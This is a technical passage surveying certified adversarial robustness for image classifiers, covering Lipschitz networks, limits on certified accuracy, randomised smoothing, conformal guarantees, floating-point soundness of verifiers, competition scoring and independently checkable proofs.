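The L2 and L-infinity rows list different kinds of guarantee. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so raising each by one brightness level (1/255) is an L2 change of about 55/255. An L2 certificate at 36/255 doesn't cover that change, while an L-infinity certificate at 2/255 covers changes of up to two levels in every value. The L2 certificate does cover a change of 30/255 to one pixel value, which is too large for the L-infinity certificate.

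Making a network larger can raise its certified accuracy, but by less than the increase in parameters might lead one to expect. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network beat the best earlier Lipschitz network by 8 points at ε = 1. At 36/255 it beat the 86-million-parameter BRONet by only half a point, although BRONet had also trained on artificially generated images. On CIFAR-10, generated images mattered more than size, raising the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Without them, making the network larger lowered its certified accuracy at that distance.

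### Does ambiguity cap certified accuracy?

Some images have no single correct label. If a small, blurry picture shows a cat with probability 80% and the back of a dog with probability 20%, even the best classifier is wrong about such pictures 20% of the time. The Bayes error is this unavoidable error averaged over all inputs. Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that requiring robustness raises the Bayes error, which limits the certified accuracy of any classifier.

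Certified accuracy can have a ceiling below 100% even when no label is ambiguous. Suppose each image is a single number, with cats spread evenly from −1 to 0 and dogs from 0 to 1. A classifier that switches from cat to dog at 0 is always right, but a perturbation of up to ε = 0.1 can change its answer on images within 0.1 of the switch, which are 10% of the total. Moving the switch doesn't help, so certified accuracy at this ε cannot exceed 90%.

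For real data, Zhang and Sun estimate how the images of each class are distributed and spread each image's label evenly over its perturbation region. They then assign every point its most likely class. Points within ε of a change of class count as failures, and so does any ambiguity that remains elsewhere. For CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity ε of 2/255, this gives a cap of 67.49%.

That number is not a proven ceiling, because the calculation averages over the spread-out images, while certified accuracy counts only the original ones. If the cats instead lie between −1.1 and −0.1 and the dogs between 0.1 and 1.1, again with ε = 0.1, a classifier that switches at 0 is correct and robust on essentially every image. The formula still gives a cap of 97.5%, because spreading moves some images into the gap between the classes.

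The estimate of the distribution is another weak point. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a bump of probability around each known image and adds the bumps up. With 3,072 dimensions and only thousands of images, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the bumps are. If the real classes are further apart than 2ε, robustness does not by itself reduce accuracy.

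Zhang and Sun reply to this objection by arguing that taking and compressing photographs always loses information, and that when people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, more than a third ended up without a fixed label. But a single dissenting annotator can be enough to leave an image without a fixed label, and their own estimate of the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 is no more than 5.2%. Most of the 32.5% of images that the cap excludes are therefore excluded because of the spreading step, not because of ambiguous labels. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), a follow-up, acknowledges that people sometimes question whether Bayes error is relevant for datasets with one definite label per image.

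The 2026 results may soon allow a direct test of the cap. The standard CNN-7 is only 1.45 points below it, and 658 images are still undecided. If at least 146 of those are robust, the network already exceeds the cap.

### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if ε is large enough. At an L-infinity ε of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier can be correct and robust on only one class, which is 10% of the images in CIFAR-10. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss is unavoidable at the much smaller ε they use.

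Zhang and Sun also cite slow progress as evidence of an inherent limit. They report that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, despite many new methods. Mao and colleagues found that networks from different certified training methods make many of the same mistakes, as one would expect if some images were inherently hard.

But the shared mistakes could also come from interval bounds, which most of the methods use and which favour small weights. De Palma notes that adversarially trained networks have clearly better standard accuracy than certified ones and resist attacks better. The teachers in those experiments had the same architecture as their students, so that architecture can represent a more accurate classifier. Resistance to attack is only an upper limit on true robustness, but standard accuracy doesn't depend on any attack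 or proof.

Changes to training alone also brought several gains. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, De Palma and colleagues raised the best standard accuracy by more than 8 points and certified accuracy by about 4, mainly by tuning the mix of attack and bound. Architecture matters too, since SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 is 5 points higher than that of the 2026 CNN-7. None of these changes altered the images or their labels, so at least that much of the lost accuracy was due to the methods. The best certified accuracy in the table at 8/255 is about 40%. A perturbation of that size changes each pixel by at most about 3% of the brightness range, which seldom makes people misread a photograph. Any inherent limit on certified accuracy at 8/255 is therefore probably far above 40%, although no current method can certify accuracy close to that limit.

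## Certificates obtained by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing works for any classifier that one can run, whereas certified training requires control over how the network is trained, and the verifiers that check the result need its weights. Smoothing builds a new classifier g from a base classifier f. To classify an input, g adds random noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the class that f predicts most often. If an adversarial example of f lies in a small region of the input space, few of the noisy copies fall in that region. A slight change to the input also shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

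### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can move before the majority can change. The noise is Gaussian, so every input value receives its own random amount with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to the winning class A, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Then g returns A for every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

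R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. For scale, an L2 change of 1.0 is enough to alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each.

The proof considers the worst base classifier f consistent with the vote shares. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker moves the input x in some direction. Class A loses votes fastest if its region is everything on x's side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. For a share pA of the noisy copies to fall in that region, the boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) away from x. When the input reaches the boundary, exactly half the copies still vote for A, so A keeps its majority after any shorter move, for any f with the same vote shares. With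 more classes, the worst case has A's region ending at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) and the runner-up's starting at −σ·Φ⁻¹(pB). Their votes tie when the input is halfway between these two boundaries, which gives the formula. The two vote shares alone cannot certify a larger L2 radius, because f might be this worst case.

In the small network from the earlier sections, a noisy copy of the centre (0, 0) falls in class A with probability 0.9936 when σ = 0.5. That gives R = 1.245, very close to the network's exact L2 radius of 1.25, because the decision boundary nearest the centre is almost straight. But R applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the network f itself. In general, f may have an adversarial example very close to an input around which g is provably robust. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) notes that smoothing is therefore unsuitable where the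 output must match the original predictor's, as in physics simulations.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify a few noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most frequent class as A.
2. Classify a fresh batch, typically 100,000 copies, and count the votes for A.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit that the true pA exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
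4. If the limit is above 0.5, return A with the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(limit), which assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes. Otherwise abstain.

The sample size caps the radius. If f returns A for all 100,000 copies, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. The procedure can't certify a larger radius with that many copies, even if f returns A for every possible input. The cap is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and only 4.3σ with a million.

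The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky batch of noise produces a wrong certificate for a given image. Hu and colleagues, who built the deterministic network LipNeXt, argue that even this is too much for security-critical uses and that lowering it takes far more copies. Their claim about copies is weak, because at an error rate of one in a million, the cap with 100,000 copies drops only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it. But no number of copies brings the error rate to zero.

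Computing time is a more serious drawback. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. A prediction without a radius is faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but g abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who moves an image almost as far as the certified radius may be able to bring the vote close enough to a tie that g abstains.

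Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count votes only among the rest, which can invalidate the certificate. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a one-dimensional counterexample with σ = 1. The classifier is confident of class 0 below −1 and of class 1 above 1, and the system discards everything in between. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the majority changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The radius is wrong because the theorem applies to shares of all copies, and the share that survives the filter changes as the input moves. If the discarded copies are included in the total, class 0 has a share of 18.4% and class 1 has 13.6%, and the formula gives the exact distance of 0.1.

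### Why the radius shrinks in high dimension

Dividing an L2 radius by √d, where d is the number of input values, gives an L-infinity radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so R = 1.16 becomes 0.021, or about 5/255. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same R becomes 0.76/255, less than one brightness level.

Other kinds of noise don't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all pixel values. If an attacker raises all d values by ε, the sum rises by ε·d, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ·√d because independent errors partly cancel. An ε of the order of σ/√d is therefore enough to change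 the vote. For σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the bound limits the L-infinity radius for the photograph to 2.3/255, about three times what Gaussian noise achieves.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. They proved that if noise guarantees a fixed L-infinity radius for all base classifiers, its variance must grow in proportion to d in 99% of the pixels, which means that the noise obscures the picture in large enough images.

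This conclusion is too pessimistic when the extra pixels only show the same scene more finely. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. If a photograph has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large. Since √d also grows by a factor of four, the L-infinity radius stays the same. The argument fails for classes that differ only in fine detail, because averaging destroys that detail.

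The bound on the L2 radius also shrinks as the dimension d grows, but only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound for symmetric noise of 5/√d times a distance within which most of the noise lies, and concludes that the L2 radius diminishes as d grows. But the length of a Gaussian noise vector is about σ·√d, as *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) notes, so the two factors of √d cancel and the bound is about 5σ in any dimension.

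The theorem in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) suggests a way out. It rules out useful L-infinity radii much above 1/√d for methods that use only the probability of a correct vote. Later proposals use more information or fewer dimensions:

- *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses a Lipschitz constant of the base classifier.
- *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes two other routes. Reducing the dimension of the data before smoothing can also save computation, while "double sampling" adds to the cost.
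- *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives each pixel its own noise level, on the grounds that some pixels matter more to the classification than others.

### Removing the noise before classifying

The theorem holds for every base classifier f, but the radius is large only if f classifies noisy images consistently, which ordinary classifiers do not do. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 by 224 photograph has a length of about 194, well over 100 times the radius of 1.16 that it helps to certify. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images.

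Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided that training by combining two public networks, a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and people mostly use it to generate pictures. Here it cleans each noisy copy, and the classifier labels the result. The certificate remains valid because the two networks together can be treated as f. Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues removed it all in one. This saved time and made the classifier more accurate, probably because every further step adds fresh noise and loses information about the original.

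The cleaned images still differ from real photographs wherever the denoiser misjudges the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that leads to especially damaging errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to denoise and classify images in one pass. On their hardware, some earlier diffusion methods took up to 52 minutes per image. Lei and colleagues' largest network took 1 minute 41 seconds per image with 100,000 noisy copies, and a smaller one took 6 seconds with 10,000.

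A higher noise level σ allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second network to choose σ for each image. The theorem holds only if that choice stays the same throughout the certified ball, so the method also smooths the second network and takes the smaller of the two radii. The error probabilities of the two certificates add up. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

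The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at three L2 radii.

| Method | Noisy copies per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images (2019) | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Public denoiser and public classifier (2022) | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| One network that denoises and classifies (2025) | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
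| Denoiser, classifier trained on its worst errors (2025) | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Noise level chosen for each image (2025) | 10,000 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

These figures are far above the deterministic ones, such as LipNeXt's 22.4% at radius 1. The 74% in the highest row calls for some caution because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so chance alone could move it by about nine points either way.

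The first four rows also choose the best σ separately for each radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. The last row describes a single classifier, which Sun and colleagues compared with the public denoiser and classifier at fixed noise levels. With σ = 0.5, the fixed-noise system certified 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0, both better than the adaptive method, but nothing at radius 2.0, which is above its cap of 1.6. With σ = 1.0, it certified 24.0% at radius 2.0 but only 47.8% at radius 0.5. On ImageNet, choosing σ for each image is therefore a compromise between the two settings and does not beat the better one at any of these radii.

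### Cheaper certificates

According to *RRISE* (2026), some methods use fewer noisy copies for easy images or reuse results from related classifiers. Both kinds of method still have to run f on noisy inputs.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of that work with a formula. The method approximates all but the network's last layer by a linear function around x, derives an approximate distribution of the class probabilities under noise, and samples from that. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this is up to 494 times as fast. Lin and colleagues argue that the certificate remains valid, but their confidence limit accounts only for the error of sampling from the approximation. If those layers are far from linear within the range of the noise, the real vote can differ from the approximate one, and the limit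 doesn't cover that difference.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, openly weaken the guarantee instead. They decide which predictions to approve using a test that needs little computation, such as whether the classifier's top score exceeds a threshold. The method limits how often, on average over future inputs, the test approves a prediction that an attack has changed. This guarantee is marginal, whereas a smoothing certificate is pointwise, meaning it applies to one particular input.

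They set the threshold by conformal risk control, which needs n calibration images from the same source as the future ones. In its basic form, it picks the most permissive threshold for which

(false approvals among the n images + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the permitted rate.

With 1,000 images and a permitted rate of 5%, the threshold can allow at most 49 false approvals. The limit is 49 rather than 50 because the calculation counts the future image as a possible failure. Since an attacker will alter that image, the calibration must be stricter. In one variant, the test runs on noisy inputs, and the argument behind the smoothing theorem limits how much an attack can raise the false approval rate. For noise with σ = 0.5 and attacks of L2 size 0.14, calibrating to 2.7% guarantees a rate of at most 5% under attack.

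On ImageNet at that radius, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images with 2,000 network runs each. The faster test approved 56.1% with 51 runs each, 50 of them to choose the label. Using smoothing only on images the test did not approve raised the total to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image. The 5% limit on false approvals is an average over all images and possible calibration sets, so it is not a guarantee for any particular class. If ambulances made up 3% of the images, the system could falsely approve every attacked ambulance and still meet the limit.

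### Guarantees for most inputs

Conformal methods can also describe a network's outputs directly. As *PCA-DDReach* (2025) explains, one draws random samples, computes a number for each, sorts the numbers and uses one of them as a limit for future samples. Suppose the number is the distance between a network's output and a predicted value. After 6,905 independent samples, one can say with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of future outputs will stay within the largest distance observed. If the true share were lower, the chance that all the samples stayed within that distance would be below 0.999^6,905, which is 0.1%. The calculation does not depend on the network's size. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies conformal methods to networks that label every pixel of an image.

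The statement covers only inputs drawn from the assumed distribution. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) warns that a conformal set contains a future sample with the stated probability but may be far from the full set of possible outputs. An attacker looks for the outputs that sampling misses. Szegedy and colleagues' digit network withstood random noise, so a sampling-based statement about such noise could have been true of it and still useless against deliberately chosen changes. But if the disturbance is sensor noise, nobody chooses the worst case, and a statement about most inputs may be what an engineer needs.

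Sampling can also help the verifiers described in earlier sections. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) replaces the proven limits on each ReLU's input with limits estimated from random points in the perturbation region. The final bounds are tighter, but they hold only with a stated confidence and for a chosen fraction of the region, so a counterexample may exist in the remainder.

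*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples only to guide the search. The method divides the input space into pieces, identifies some as safe and others as unsafe, and adds up the probabilities of each group. This gives a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. If the safe pieces have a total probability of 97% and the unsafe ones 1%, the true probability lies between 97% and 99%.

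### Certifying a network without seeing inside it

Randomised smoothing and the basic conformal methods need only a network's answers to queries. A customer could therefore smooth a classifier that a company offers as an online service without having its weights or knowing how it works. Certifying one image would take thousands of queries, and the company would have to leave the network unchanged while they ran. The certificate would cover only the customer's own vote over the answers, so it would not protect other users who send single images to the service.

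Smoothing avoids the exponential search of exact verification because it certifies a classifier that is stable by construction and accepts a small chance of error. The proof requires no understanding of what the base network computes. But the theorem in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* applies only to methods that use nothing but the base network's votes on noisy inputs. Information about the network's internals, such as a Lipschitz constant, is one of the few ways to certify a larger radius from the same votes.

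## Checking the verifier and the deployed program

The proofs in the previous sections mostly concern a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed program rounds almost every result. The verifier also rounds, and it may contain bugs. Even if the proof method is correct, someone still has to check that the deployed program behaves like the network in the proof and that the verifier's answer is right.

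### The same sum with two answers

Computers store most numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant binary digits times a power of two. The 32-bit format keeps 24 digits and the 64-bit format keeps 53. Just above 2^24, the 32-bit format can store only every second whole number, so 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. As a result,

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24

is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

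The order of a sum matters as well. In 64-bit arithmetic,

(2^53 + 1) + 1 = 2^53, but 2^53 + (1 + 1) = 2^53 + 2.

On the left, rounding removes each 1 as soon as the computer adds it. A layer of a network adds hundreds or thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch. Parallel hardware can also change the order from one run to the next. The same weights can therefore produce several slightly different functions.

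The differences are usually tiny. In the small network from the earlier sections, 32-bit rounding changes the margin m by less than a millionth anywhere on the square. The margin's true minimum is 0.5, so the program still predicts class A everywhere. Rounding can change a prediction when the margin is extremely small, or when large numbers inside the network almost cancel, as they do in the first sum above.

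### Bounds that miss the program's output

Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so the interval still contains the exact value. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that the deployed program's output can still fall outside that interval. Suppose a verifier bounds 2^53 + 1 + 1 by adding the two 1s first. Its interval contains only the exact sum, 2^53 + 2. A double-precision program that adds from left to right returns 2^53, which is outside the interval.

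Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds cover the exact output, and practically sound if they cover every output the deployed program can produce. They proved that interval bounds and more elaborate methods such as CROWN can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. The problem disappears if the program always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rule.

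To test existing verifiers, the researchers altered a digit classifier so that it worked normally under some kinds of arithmetic and gave wrong answers under others. One altered network, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, classified 98.11% of test images correctly when given them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when given them one at a time. The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, two of the methods behind α,β-CROWN.

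None of the ten verifier configurations detected the problem in a network that misbehaved at a different precision from the verifier's. Three other networks behaved differently depending on the order of addition. All ten configurations detected the problem in the easiest of these, four detected it in the next, and none detected it in the hardest. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes to luck, since those tools happened to use wider intervals or perhaps a different order. The hardest network behaved normally in all eight computing environments they tried, so the verifiers missed an order that is possible but was never observed.

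Covering every order exactly would be expensive. Ten numbers can be added in pairs in more than 34 million ways, and no simple rule, such as starting with the largest number, always gives the smallest possible result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the smallest or largest result is NP-hard, as a closely related problem is. But a sound verifier doesn't need the exact extremes, only an allowance that is large enough. Classical error analysis provides one. Whatever the order, the computed sum of n products differs from the exact sum by at most

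((1 + u)^n − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

plus a minute term for results very close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2^−24 in the 32-bit format. This allowance takes little work to compute, but it can be much larger than the real error, so a verifier that uses it proves less.

### A Lipschitz certificate for the rounded network

Murray applied this analysis to Lipschitz certificates. The ordinary check requires the margin m(x) to exceed K·ε, where the Lipschitz constant K usually overestimates how fast the margin can fall. Murray tested whether this surplus absorbs the rounding errors, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates in exact fractions and whose code they had proved correct. Their proof assumes that the network also computes exactly.

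The search found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested. In 32-bit arithmetic, their radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, they were between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii people normally certify, the search found no false certificates for ordinary test images in 32-bit arithmetic.

An adversary who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray altered the three networks to greatly increase their rounding errors while reducing their accuracy by less than two percentage points. The old certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 digit images, and the search refuted 24 of them at the standard radius. For the other two classifiers, it refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9%. A buyer therefore cannot assume that rounding is harmless in a network from an untrusted supplier.

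A larger K would not help, because the rounded program has no Lipschitz constant at all. Rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. The corrected check instead goes through the exact network. Write m_run for the margin that the program computes, E_x for a bound on its rounding error at x, and E_ball for a bound on that error anywhere within ε of x. For every x′ in that region,

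m_run(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball ≥ m(x) − K·ε − E_ball ≥ m_run(x) − E_x − K·ε − E_ball.

If the last expression is above 0 for every wrong class, the program's prediction cannot change. The certifier computes the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by at most roughly its spectral norm and adds new rounding errors. The certifier also checks that no number can grow too large for the format.

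The table gives the share of test inputs that each check certifies for four of the six networks, all run in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic, measures how much the two results differ at x, and uses these measurements to replace some of the worst-case estimates.

| Data | Ignoring the network's rounding | Corrected check | Corrected check with 64-bit measurements |
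|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

A network of the same design lost only 1.16 points on handwritten characters, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the input, and the L2 length of a CIFAR-10 image is about 200 times the certified radius, compared with about 35 times for the characters.

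In 16-bit arithmetic, the corrected check certifies nothing. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, and the unit roundoff u is 2^−11, so the allowance for rounding error is about 3.5 times the sum of the products' absolute values. Many AI processors multiply in 16 bits but add in 32, which causes much less error. Murray's theory does not yet cover that combination.

Rounding can reduce certified accuracy far more with other methods. Murray compared the certifier with GPUPoly, a graphics-processor version of DeepPoly that also accounts for rounding in the network. For four of five image classifiers, GPUPoly's 32-bit analysis gave a certified accuracy of 0.02% or less. GPUPoly adds a margin for rounding error at every product in its analysis, and these margins build up through the layers.

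### Wrong answers in the competition

A verifier can err by reporting a proof of a false property, or by reporting a violation and supplying an input that does not violate the property. The second error is easier to detect, because anyone can run the network on the input. This test still depends on rounding, so an input very close to the limit may be a counterexample on one machine and not on another.

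Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, which can change the answer. On a square of radius 1.2499, the small network's margin is always at least 0.0002, so the property holds. If the organisers allowed inputs to exceed the limit by 0.0002, (1.2501, 0) would count as a counterexample, since m is −0.0002 there. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers would be correct under the rules.

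Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly. The organisers then computed the output with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. The rule makes the decision repeatable, but it does not show what the network would output on other hardware, and ONNX Runtime's own calculations are also rounded.

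The table lists every tool with penalised answers in the regular track. The count includes both wrong verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples.

| Tool | Correct answers | Penalised answers | Where the penalties occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 of the 24 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
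| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Slanted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Most of Agate's penalties were for faulty counterexamples. Its developer found a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, and the organisers accepted none of its counterexamples. Of the 186 ACAS Xu properties, 139 hold and 47 do not. ACT correctly refuted 46 of the 47, so at most one of its three penalties on these properties can be for a false proof, and at least two were for faulty counterexamples. For NeuralSAT, nnenum and α,β-CROWN, the totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples.

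The scoring can also miss false proofs, because a tool loses points for one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation. Its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound, yet the competition credited it with 204 proofs. On a set of 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image classifier, ACT reported proofs for all 200 and α,β-CROWN for 123. ACT may be right, but the people who proposed the set had removed images for which an attack found an adversarial example, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

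### Tests with known answers

Two benchmarks address this weakness by including problems whose answers their designers know in advance. SAT ReLU encodes 50 logic puzzles that have a solution and 50 that have none, using a construction much like the one in the hardness proof. A solution is a counterexample, so the correct verdict is known for all 100 networks. The test is also sensitive to rounding, because the network's second output is never negative and a counterexample must make it exactly 0. A tiny error in a computed bound could therefore rule out a real solution. CORA correctly proved all 50 unsolvable cases, so its one penalty was for a puzzle that has a solution. It either reported a false proof or correctly reported a violation but supplied a faulty input.

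SoundnessBench is built with counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. It has 60 problems and two networks, the larger with 1.7 million parameters. SuperSimple, which relies on a standard attack, found no counterexamples, whereas α,β-CROWN found 45, so at most 15 of the properties are true. NeuralSAT correctly proved 14, so at least seven of its eight penalties were for false properties, for which it reported either a false proof or a faulty counterexample.

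Such tests can expose a bug but cannot show that a verifier has none, and they cover only the kinds of network that someone thought to include. α,β-CROWN's only penalty came on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed.

### A proof that someone else can check

A verifier doesn't have to be trusted if it records its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. A counterexample is already such a proof when a property is violated, but when the property holds, the verifier has to record why each case in its search contains no violation.

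The small network provides an example. Its search first considered the half of the square where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, so h1 = 0. A violation there would need h2 to be at least 2.5. The proof for this case consists of four inequalities and a multiplier for each:

| Inequality | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 1 | Edge of the square | 1/2 |
| −x2 ≤ 1 | Edge of the square | 1/2 |
| h2 − (x1 − x2)/2 ≤ 1 | Upper line of the ReLU triangle | 1 |
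| −h2 ≤ −2.5 | Assumed violation | 1 |

If we multiply each inequality by its number and add the results, every variable cancels and we are left with 0 ≤ −0.5. This is impossible, so this half contains no violation. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities like these has no solution. The other two cases of the search have similar lists.

An independent checker then does the following:

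1. It reads the weights and the specification and writes out the equations of the network.
2. It confirms that the cases cover the whole region, meaning that every split includes both the active and the inactive case.
3. It confirms that every inequality follows from the region, the weights, a ReLU's case or a valid relaxation.
4. It multiplies and adds in exact fractions, and accepts the proof only if every case ends in a contradiction.

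The checker needs no attacks, rules for choosing splits or GPU code, which are the parts of a verifier most likely to contain bugs. If a bug produces the wrong multipliers, the sum does not give a contradiction and the checker rejects the proof. A faulty verifier can therefore fail to prove a true property, but a correct checker will reject any proof of a false one.

The proof needs a list for every case, so its length grows with the search, sometimes exponentially. It also assumes exact arithmetic, so applying it to the deployed program requires a separate bound on rounding errors. This is easy for the small network, because an error of less than a millionth cannot cancel a margin of 0.5.

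### TorchLean and verified certifiers

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) built such a checker into *TorchLean*, a system for defining, running and verifying networks in the proof assistant Lean. Lean checks each step of a proof with a small core called the kernel. Errors can also arise before verification starts, because developers usually convert a trained network into another file format for the verifier. The conversion may change how the program pads an image or which numbers it adds a constant to, and the verifier then proves a property of the wrong function. To address this, TorchLean uses one definition of the network for both running and verifying it.

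An outside solver can search for bounds on each layer. TorchLean then checks the results and rejects bounds that it cannot reproduce. It confirms that the layers fit together, that the bounds on each operation follow from those before it, that the choices of active and inactive ReLUs are consistent, and that the final bounds imply the property.

The networks are still small. One is a single-layer classifier of 8 by 8 digit images. It was correct on 349 of 360 test images, and the checker certified 318 of them at an L-infinity ε of 0.02, taking about 0.03 milliseconds each. On 30 problems with larger digit classifiers, TorchLean's own bounds proved 6. An outside solver reported proofs for 13, but those don't count as verified until Lean has checked them.

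Even the 6 proofs depend on the computer's built-in floating-point arithmetic, which TorchLean used to calculate the bounds quickly but which Lean's kernel cannot check. George and colleagues also wrote an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, but it is very slow. In a test that refined a neural controller, one stage took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with this model. Lean's fast graphics-processor routines have not been proved correct, so users must trust or test them.

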